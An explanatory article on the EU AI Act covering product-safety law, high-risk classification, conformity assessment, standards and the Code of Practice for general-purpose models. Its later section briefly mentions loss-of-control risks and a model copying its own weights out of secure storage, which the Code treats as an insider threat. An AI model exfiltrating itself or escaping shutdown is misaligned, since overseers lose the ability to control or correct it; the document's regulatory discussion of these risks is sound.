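# What "safety" means in the EU AI Act: product safety, systemic risk and the researchers' sense of the word

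## What European product law means by safety, and which AI systems it covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, sets common rules for AI systems across all member states. It bans a few practices outright, but most of its detailed duties concern a class of systems it labels high-risk. The drafters modelled those duties on the law that already governs lifts, toys and medical devices, and adopted that law's idea of safety. In most of the Act, an AI system is "safe" if its provider has reduced the risks from its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse to an acceptable level. The provider is the company or person that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending EU regulation in force since 27 July 2026, changed which systems count as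 high-risk but did not change this idea of safety. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules.

### How a lift reaches the market

Lawyers call the common template for European product laws the New Legislative Framework (NLF). A passenger lift shows how it works.

The Lifts Directive of 2014 sets essential requirements, which are broad results that every lift must achieve. One of them is that motorised doors must have a device to prevent crushing while they move. The directive doesn't specify how hard a door may push or how the device should detect a person. Those details belong in a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Following the standard is voluntary, but once the Official Journal has cited it, authorities presume that a lift built to it meets the requirements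 it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A company that uses its own solution instead has to prove that the solution meets the requirements.

The product then goes through conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether it meets the requirements. Many manufacturers can do this alone, but the assessment of a lift always involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for such checks. The installer, who has the manufacturer's role in lift law, then signs a declaration of conformity and fixes the CE marking in the lift car. The marking is the installer's own statement that the lift complies, and it allows the lift to be sold in every member state. National market surveillance authorities can later inspect the lift, demand its documents and order the installer to correct any problems.

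Before 1985, the European Community tried to write technical specifications into directives product by product, and governments had to approve them unanimously. The 1985 New Approach limited legislation to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. In 2008, a regulation on accreditation set up supervision of the organisations that check products, and a companion decision provided a model text for future product laws, with shared definitions, duties and a set of assessment procedures to choose from. A 2019 regulation strengthened market surveillance. The AI Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, call the three instruments from 2008 and 2019 the New Legislative Framework (NLF).

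*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by four staff members of Germany's national accreditation body, traces the Commission's reasons for using the template again. In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission noted that AI would be built into many products that already had to pass a check, and that a separate check for the AI would duplicate the work. It wanted to use the "conformity assessment mechanisms that already exist". Its 2021 proposal for the Act therefore adopted the NLF's structure, so that an assessor could include the AI requirements in the existing check of a lift or medical device. Another reason was that some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules. The European Union based the Act mainly on its treaty power over the internal market, which it has long used to replace diverging national product rules with one set.

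### Risk, and how much of it is acceptable

A lift that has passed all these steps can still hurt someone, and the definitions in European law allow for that. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A small chance of death and a large chance of bruising are both risks in this sense, and a designer can lower either by making the harm less likely or less severe.

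The Act has no matching definition of a safe AI system. The nearest is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety* (2023), which covers consumer products where no more specific EU safety law does. It defines a safe product as one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use. Any such risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. Every other product is "dangerous". Anyone judging a product has to consider its design and instructions, the other products it will probably connect to, and users such as children and older people. They must also consider any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", which can include software that changes after sale. A product is not dangerous just because a rival sells a safer one. An authority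 with evidence that a product is dangerous can act against it even if it follows all the standards.

For high-risk AI, the corresponding test is in the Act's risk management rules, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The provider must run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It then estimates and evaluates the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, adds any risks that monitoring after sale finds, and chooses countermeasures. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks that remain, it adds controls and gives deployers (the organisations that use the system) the information and, where appropriate,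 the training they need. The risk left after these measures, called residual risk, must be at a level "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider runs the process, so it judges first, and a notified body or an authority may later disagree. The article also sets no numerical limit on risk. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which they choose to suit the intended purpose. For example, the provider of a camera system that detects people in a lift doorway would set in advance the share of people the system may miss, then measure whether it misses fewer. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It would be hard to apply to a harm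 that arises from thousands of companies adopting similar systems at once and that none of them could engineer away.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the requirement that residual risk be acceptable with the principles of precaution and proportionality and with ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that test, from British safety law, a company may stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The comparison is useful, but Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible and does not mention cost. A provider that stops earlier because of expense therefore has to argue that the remaining risk is "acceptable", and no court has yet had to decide how far that word allows for expense.

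Much also depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. The Act takes this purpose from the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation together, so a company cannot advertise a use and disclaim it in the manual. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* therefore set out two things to settle before classifying a system, namely whether it is an AI system and what purpose the provider has specified. Misuse counts only if it is reasonably foreseeable.

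### Fundamental rights beside health and safety

Lift law protects people's bodies and, to some extent, their property. The AI Act also protects the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, which its opening recital lists beside health and safety and describes as including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The harm may be physical, psychological, societal or economic. Strictly speaking, safety is only one of the interests the Act protects. Software that ranks job applicants and marks women down doesn't physically injure anyone, but Article 9 requires its provider to manage the risk of discrimination, just as a lift company has to manage the risk of physical injury.

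Product safety methods fit some AI harms awkwardly. Engineers can count injuries per million door movements, but it is hard to count unfair rejections that applicants never hear about. It is also strange to calculate an "acceptable" residual amount of discrimination when each applicant has a right not to suffer it. Jacobs and colleagues raise the more practical problem that procedures suited to defects in physical production may not detect a system that grows more biased over time because its own outputs, or its users' reactions, feed back into it.

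### The two routes to high-risk status

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition, classifies systems as high-risk in two ways, one based on products and the other on a list of uses.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Section A of the annex now lists eleven laws, covering lifts, toys, radio equipment and medical devices, among other things. If the maker may check the product alone, an AI feature in it is not high-risk under this route, whatever the feature does.

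The meaning of "required" in this second condition is disputed. Some of the Annex I laws let manufacturers of certain products, such as some boats and toys, skip the outside check if they apply harmonised standards. On a literal reading, no check of such a product is required, so the AI in it is not high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues reject that reading. Article 43 of the Act contains a special rule for makers of high-risk systems who use this option, and the rule would never apply if using the option removed the high-risk status. The 2026 amendments support their view, since they rewrote Article 43 to confirm that a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may keep the option. This assumes that the AI is still high-risk when the manufacturer uses the option.

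The list of uses is in Annex III, which Article 6(2) brings into the class. It has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services such as credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

This category includes hiring software, although no product law ever required an outside check of it. Most uses in the category threaten people's rights and opportunities more than their physical safety, so this is where the Act departs furthest from the product law it is modelled on.

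Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work a person has already completed. This exemption could plausibly cover a tool that finds duplicate applications in a recruiter's inbox. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that scores candidates on their predicted performance could not qualify. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, documents the assessment and registers the system. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples. Its consultation on the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, ran until 23 July 2026.

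### What counts as a safety component

On the product route, most disputes will concern the term "safety component". Under the 2024 definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of persons or property. Nobody had defined "safety function". In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union conceded that the definition was too unclear for providers to apply and might cover systems whose risks did not justify it.

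The new wording keeps both tests and adds a clause to the purpose test (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows the old and new wording side by side). A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and being part of a regulated product is not enough by itself.

Three new paragraphs in Article 6 work out the consequences:

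- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- **Article 6(1b)** overrides that exclusion where the system's failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- **Article 6(1c)** concerns the outside check. If a product needs one solely because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals, the check does not count towards high-risk status.

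A lift might have two AI systems. One learns when people travel, parks idle cars where the next call is likely and puts the motor on standby at night. Its purpose is to save energy, and if it fails, people wait longer, so under Article 6(1a) it is not a safety component. The other system watches the doorway through a camera and stops the doors from closing on a person. It is a safety component because its only purpose is to prevent injury. It is also high-risk because every new lift needs an outside check, and the duties for high-risk systems will apply to it from 2 August 2028.

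Suppose the energy-saver also controls the drive as the car approaches a floor, and a fault could make the car move while someone is stepping out. Although the provider still sells it to save electricity, the system is a safety component under Article 6(1b) because its failure would endanger passengers. One way to avoid this classification might be to redesign the lift so that a conventional circuit blocks any movement while the doors are open, whatever the AI commands. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because the new paragraphs do not specify whether to judge the AI's failure with the lift's other protections working or without them. They also set no minimum probability for the danger.

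The definition in Article 3 covers danger to "persons or property", but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An energy-saver whose failure could burn out the lift's motor but hurt nobody therefore seems to meet the definition but also fall under the exclusion.

### Machinery moves to Section B

Machinery was the first entry in Section A of Annex I until 2026, when it moved to Section B, which already contained the laws on cars, trains, ships and aircraft. Lifts stayed in Section A. The Act's classification rule still applies to products in Section B, as do some provisions on real-world testing and on amending the sector laws, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly.

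So an AI system that halts a robot arm when a worker comes too close can still be high-risk, but the requirements for it will come from the Machinery Regulation of 2023. The Commission has to add AI requirements to that regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements, keep the level of protection consistent and apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union justified the move by citing the risk of overlap between the two regulations and the particular nature of the machinery sector. The Commission's mandate is to add "health and safety requirements", so it is unclear how much of the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights will carry over, and this will depend on how the delegated acts are drafted.

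The European Parliament wanted to transfer every law in Section A. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, recorded in an April negotiating note that the idea had no support in the Council, and only the machinery law was transferred. For the laws that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a sector's own rules already protect people at least as well as particular duties in the AI Act, so that those duties can be limited.

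### The gap for custom-made medical devices

The product route covers an AI system only if a sector law requires an outside check, so any exception to that requirement also narrows the route. Jacobs and colleagues found a serious exception in the Medical Devices Regulation. A custom-made device, produced to a prescription for one patient, needs no third-party assessment even if its class would normally require one, unless it is an implantable device in Class III, the highest risk class. Any AI that serves as a safety component in an exempt device therefore fails the second condition of Article 6(1) and is not high-risk.

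Their example is custom-made software that guides a diagnosis or treatment where a wrong decision could kill the patient or do irreversible damage. Such software is in Class III but is not implantable. Neither the Act's requirements for high-risk systems nor the duties of their providers apply to it, unless it also serves a use listed in Annex III. Medical device law still protects patients by other means. But legislators wrote most of the sector laws before they had AI in mind, and according to the AI Act's recitals, those laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. Jacobs and colleagues call the omission a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction.

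Their article was reviewed before the Omnibus became law, but the Omnibus does not close the gap. Under Article 6(1b), software is a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. The separate condition of a mandatory outside check still applies, however, and custom-made software of this kind does not meet it.

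## How a high-risk AI system is shown to comply

Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider has to show that it meets Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which contain the essential requirements:

- **Article 9:** the provider manages risks and brings the residual risk down to an acceptable level.
- **Article 10:** the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider has looked for biases and corrected them.
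- **Article 11:** technical documentation demonstrates that the system complies.
- **Article 12:** the system automatically logs events while it runs.
- **Article 13:** deployers get instructions that let them interpret the output and know its limits.
- **Article 14:** people can oversee the system, override it and stop it.
- **Article 15:** the system is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

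Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system. The provider must have written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, with named staff responsible for them. Small companies may use simpler procedures.

Article 43 determines who checks all this. There are three procedures, and the choice depends mainly on why the system is high-risk.

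### A hiring tool, checked by its provider

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, a high-risk use under Annex III, does most of its compliance work before the formal check. For instance, it has to examine whether the past applications it trained the software on misrepresent any groups. The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added Article 4a, which allows the company to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not do. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, if not earlier.

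The company carries out the check itself under Annex VI, a procedure called internal control, and no outside body has to see the software. The company verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the software in an EU database.

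Internal control is the only procedure for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, credit and migration. Most Annex III systems will therefore reach the market after only their provider has checked them. The legislators explain in Recital 125 of the Act that professional certifiers had experience of product safety but the risks here were of a different nature, so outside checks should stay limited at first. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these seven areas through delegated acts under Article 43(6).

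The provider takes on legal responsibility when it signs. An authority can later demand the documentation, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provider must also repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. But as Jacobs and colleagues point out, Annex VI requires only one assessment of the quality management system and the arrangements for monitoring after sale. Nobody has to check later whether the company follows its own procedures.

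### Biometrics and the notified body

The remaining Annex III area is biometrics, which includes emotion recognition and remote identification of people. The provider of a biometric system may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. Otherwise it must have a notified body assess the system under Annex VII.

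The notified body first audits the quality management system. It then examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data, and can ask for more evidence or run its own tests. If these are not enough, it can demand access to the trained model. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After approval, the body carries out periodic audits and can test the system further.

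Special arrangements apply to two kinds of biometric system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. If a provider builds the system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on such models, is normally responsible for the assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which the provider pays.

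### A medical device, checked under medical device law

For products in Section A of Annex I, Article 43(3) directs the provider to the procedure in the product's own law. For example, the Medical Devices Regulation gives two options to the manufacturer of software that marks suspected tumours on lung scans and belongs to Class IIb, the second-highest of the four medical device classes. A notified body can audit the manufacturer's quality management system and assess the technical documentation, or it can examine a representative example of the device, after which a further procedure checks whether the devices produced match it.

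Whichever option the manufacturer picks, the AI Act requires the assessment to cover Articles 9 to 15 and the quality management system under Article 17. The manufacturer can merge that system with the one it already runs for medical device law. The Omnibus settled that the manufacturer follows only the medical device procedure even if the software also serves an Annex III use, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

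The notified body needs to understand both medicine and AI. A body already notified under one of the sector laws may assess high-risk AI if that notification covered the AI Act's main requirements on independence and expertise. It must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Designations will now specify the technologies a body may assess, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

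### Product tests without audits

Jacobs and colleagues built a table to find out which procedure applies to which product. They listed all the procedures down one side and the product categories in the Section A laws along the top, then marked every permitted combination, using numbers to show the alternatives open to a manufacturer. The 2008 model text offers eight basic procedures, called modules A to H, some with variants. The table shows that all eight are available for at least some products.

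Annex VII of the AI Act largely copies module H1, which combines a full audit of quality assurance with an examination of the design. Among the sector laws, only those on lifts and cableways offer H1. Other products can follow quite different procedures. For protective equipment in the middle risk category, for example, a notified body examines and tests the product type but does not audit the organisation (module B), and the manufacturer alone then makes sure that production matches the type (module C).

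A single inspection may be enough for a helmet, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is not enough for AI, because a system that keeps learning can change afterwards and an opaque model may behave in ways the inspection doesn't reveal. The assessor therefore needs to know how the company notices and handles unexpected behaviour, and someone has to check over time that it does so. The original Article 43(3) carried over only Annex VII's points on technical documentation and testing, so an audit took place only if the sector law required one.

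The Commission tried to correct this in its Omnibus proposal by requiring an assessment of the quality management system for all these products. But it also deleted the sentence that carried over the points on documentation and testing. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite problem. Under a procedure that relies on quality assurance alone, such as module H, a notified body could approve the company without testing its AI.

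The adopted text avoids that outcome. The European Parliament and Council kept the audit requirement and restored the deleted sentence in a longer form, so on paper both the company and its AI are now assessed. Article 43(3) applies point 3 of Annex VII, on the initial audit, and point 5, on later surveillance. It also applies points 4.3 to 4.5 and the fifth paragraph of point 4.6, on documentation, testing and retraining.

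The new wording is unclear about products that manufacturers may check themselves. A sector law may allow this if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. But points 3 and 5 of Annex VII describe audits by a notified body, and Article 43(3) does not specify who performs them when no notified body takes part.

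The amendments did not add a later audit to Annex VI either, so the hiring tool will face no outside audits, unlike software that reads scans, which will face recurring ones. Jacobs and colleagues had fewer complaints about the assessors, finding that the accreditation standards for notified bodies mostly require the right competence.

### How a standard gains legal force

Articles 9 to 15 leave much of the detail to harmonised standards. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure for any kind of system.

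The European Commission described how a committee's standard becomes part of the law in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, the Commission sent its formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee's experts draft the text and must report to the Commission every six months. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they cannot vote and do not draft the text.

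The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity takes effect. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The European Commission noted in its revised request for AI standards that following a standard gives a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15 only to the extent that the standard covers them. A company that follows a standard on logging still has to prove by other means that its training data meet the Act's requirements.

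### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. They missed it, and the Commission issued a revised request that year, but the work kept falling behind schedule. The draft on quality management, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), was due to enter public enquiry, the stage for outside comments, on 10 September 2025 but did not do so until 30 October.

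The duties for Annex III systems were meant to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The Omnibus came into force six days before the first date and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reasons given in its recitals are that the standards and guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

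Many systems will have longer than that. A system already on the market when the duties begin to apply does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model. The hiring company could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without a conformity assessment. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

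The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a route to compliance with Article 17 in particular, and as one of the first in a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging, but gives no dates for the rest.

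This standard has a narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything" suggests. The Commission's revised request does not tie the presumption of conformity to Article 17. An amendment to Article 40 in the Omnibus does refer to a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17, so the legislators evidently thought one possible, but the two texts are hard to reconcile. A quality management standard also cannot by itself cover Articles 9 to 15. Until standards or common specifications cover those articles, a provider of biometric systems cannot choose internal control, and a manufacturer cannot self-assess a product with high-risk AI, even if its sector law otherwise allows self-assessment.

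### Standards bodies and fundamental rights

A more basic objection is that private standards bodies should not decide questions of fundamental rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised it in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), soon after the Commission proposed the law. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in standardisation, where Parliament has no binding veto and civil society groups have few resources to take part. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung made a related criticism of the final Act in 2024.

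The provider of the hiring tool could aim to shortlist equal shares of the women and men who apply, or to give qualified women and qualified men the same chance of being shortlisted. When the two groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified, the software generally cannot do both. A standard that prescribed one measure would settle a matter on which lawyers and politicians disagree. A standard could instead require the provider to choose a measure and document its reasons, but then the provider would settle the matter itself and could still enjoy a presumption of conformity.

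Defenders of the system can rightly reply that standards are legally voluntary, but a biometrics provider that departs from them must pay for a notified body, and any other provider that does so loses the presumption of conformity. As a safeguard, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if the standards insufficiently address fundamental rights. This puts a public institution in charge, but only if the Commission recognises the deficiency and acts on it.

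In its defence, the Commission points to its review of each standard. It told the Ombudsman that it would use in-house experts, who had practised in February 2025 by reviewing all the drafts then available. It also acknowledged that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the essential requirements. This limit works well enough for a standard on the strength of a lift cable, but in the hiring example, either measure of fairness might plausibly satisfy Article 10, so the committee's choice between them could stand.

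Outsiders also have difficulty learning who makes such choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the minutes of one working group. The responsible department answered that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the drafting should be open because the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working papers.

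The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. She publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

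The Ombudsman's decision supports the Commission more on accountability than on whether the committees are suitable. An Ombudsman examines how an institution administers the law, and the legislators chose to rely on private standards. The Commission's review of standards has also been little tested so far. The first standard to pass it, EN 18286, covers how a company organises its work, and the harder questions about data and bias fall under Article 10.

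## Systemic risk and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The duties for high-risk systems depend on a system's intended purpose, but a large language model has no single intended purpose. One customer may use the model to draft contracts and another to answer patients' questions, and the developer often learns of these uses only after release. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its use and had no chapter for such models.

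Under that proposal, a company that built a hiring tool on another firm's model would have been the provider of a high-risk system. It would have been responsible for the training data and the model, even though only the model's developer had seen the data and could retrain the model. The developer would have had few duties unless it specified a high-risk purpose itself. A list of uses also could not cover dangers that come from a model's abilities. A model that can help someone make a pathogen has that ability whatever its customers use it for.

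In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems". Parliament's version of June 2023 gave developers of "foundation models" their own duties. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Providers of these models generally have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties.

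### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in a single sentence with several conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) explains that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A harm that older, weaker models could cause just as easily is therefore outside the definition.
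- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". This can be due to the models' reach, for example because millions of people use them, or to their negative effects.
- Those effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so nobody has to wait for an accident. They may concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A flaw in one model can spread to every product that other companies build on it.

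Safety is only one of five interests in this definition, and the harm can be much more diffuse than an injury from a lift door. What the definition covers also changes over time, because it depends on a comparison with the most advanced models. A capability that was exceptional in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, and a risk that depends on it may then no longer legally count as systemic, even if it is just as dangerous.

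Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It also notes that international approaches have identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and for models that copy themselves or train other models. This is as close as the Act comes to the language of AI safety researchers. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but creates no duty by itself, so the passage matters mainly because the Code of Practice draws on it.

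### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications).

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, which gives six operations in total. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

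6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25

This model is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens it would be just under, at 9.6 × 10^24, although computation for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data also counts towards the total.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

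In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council left the Article 51 threshold unchanged and kept the Commission's power to adjust it by delegated act. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked the Commission to act, suggesting that it raise the threshold, add measures of capability or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they explained that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. The problem comes from the definition itself, since a fixed amount of computation cannot keep identifying the most advanced models as training budgets grow.

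### From Article 55 to the Code

Article 55 gives providers of these models four additional duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may arise from its development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

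The article does not explain how to do any of this, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice. The Commission published the Code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the chapter into ten commitments, which together form a procedure.

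Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing a model that is unusually good at biology. It starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will manage systemic risks. This must include its criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it would need at each level of risk and an estimate of when its models will reach the next level. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

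It then identifies the risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

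The company must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that ranges from public mental health to concentration of power. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The company then analyses the risks. For the biological risk, it might run an uplift study, which compares how far volunteers get on a task with and without the model. The analysis must use state-of-the-art methods and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm. The Code allows it to use ratings instead of numbers, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

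The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it sets itself under Measure 4.1 of the Code. For each of the four risks above, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin and justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. Because the Code does not prescribe where to draw the line, this company might draw it at a model that gives useful help to people with no training in biology, while a competitor might tolerate that and draw it at a model that helps experts. If the risk is above its own line, the company must not go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

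The safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or releasing it only to vetted users at first. The company must also protect the model against theft by attackers that include insiders and groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code counts a model that copies its own weights (its learned parameters) out of secure storage as an insider.

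By the time of release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also include any available reports from independent evaluators or justify why none took part. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version on time.

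Reporting continues after release. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death, counted from when it learns its model was involved. It must also generally update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months.

Finally, the company assigns responsibility for these tasks among its managers. If it follows the model arrangement in the Code, a board committee oversees the risks, and at least one executive who does not also run research or product development monitors how the company manages them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting these provisions, focuses on the division of roles because providers most need clarification there.

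### How this differs from product law

| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the duties | Listed use or regulated product | Capabilities of the model |
| Check before release | By the provider or a notified body | By the provider; no notified body |
| Approval before release | From a notified body in some cases | None |
| Marking | CE marking | None |
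| Source of technical detail | Harmonised standards, mostly unfinished | Code of Practice |
| Effect of following it | Presumption of conformity | No presumption of conformity |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | AI Office |

Article 55 allows for harmonised standards, which would bring a presumption of conformity. But according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026. It presented the Code as a comparable tool instead.

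The Code has less legal force than a standard. Recital 41 of the Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and specifies that they grant no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this Code is adequate.

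The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory could carry out every step and still be in breach of Article 55. Signing is still useful, because the company and the AI Office then work from the same text. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

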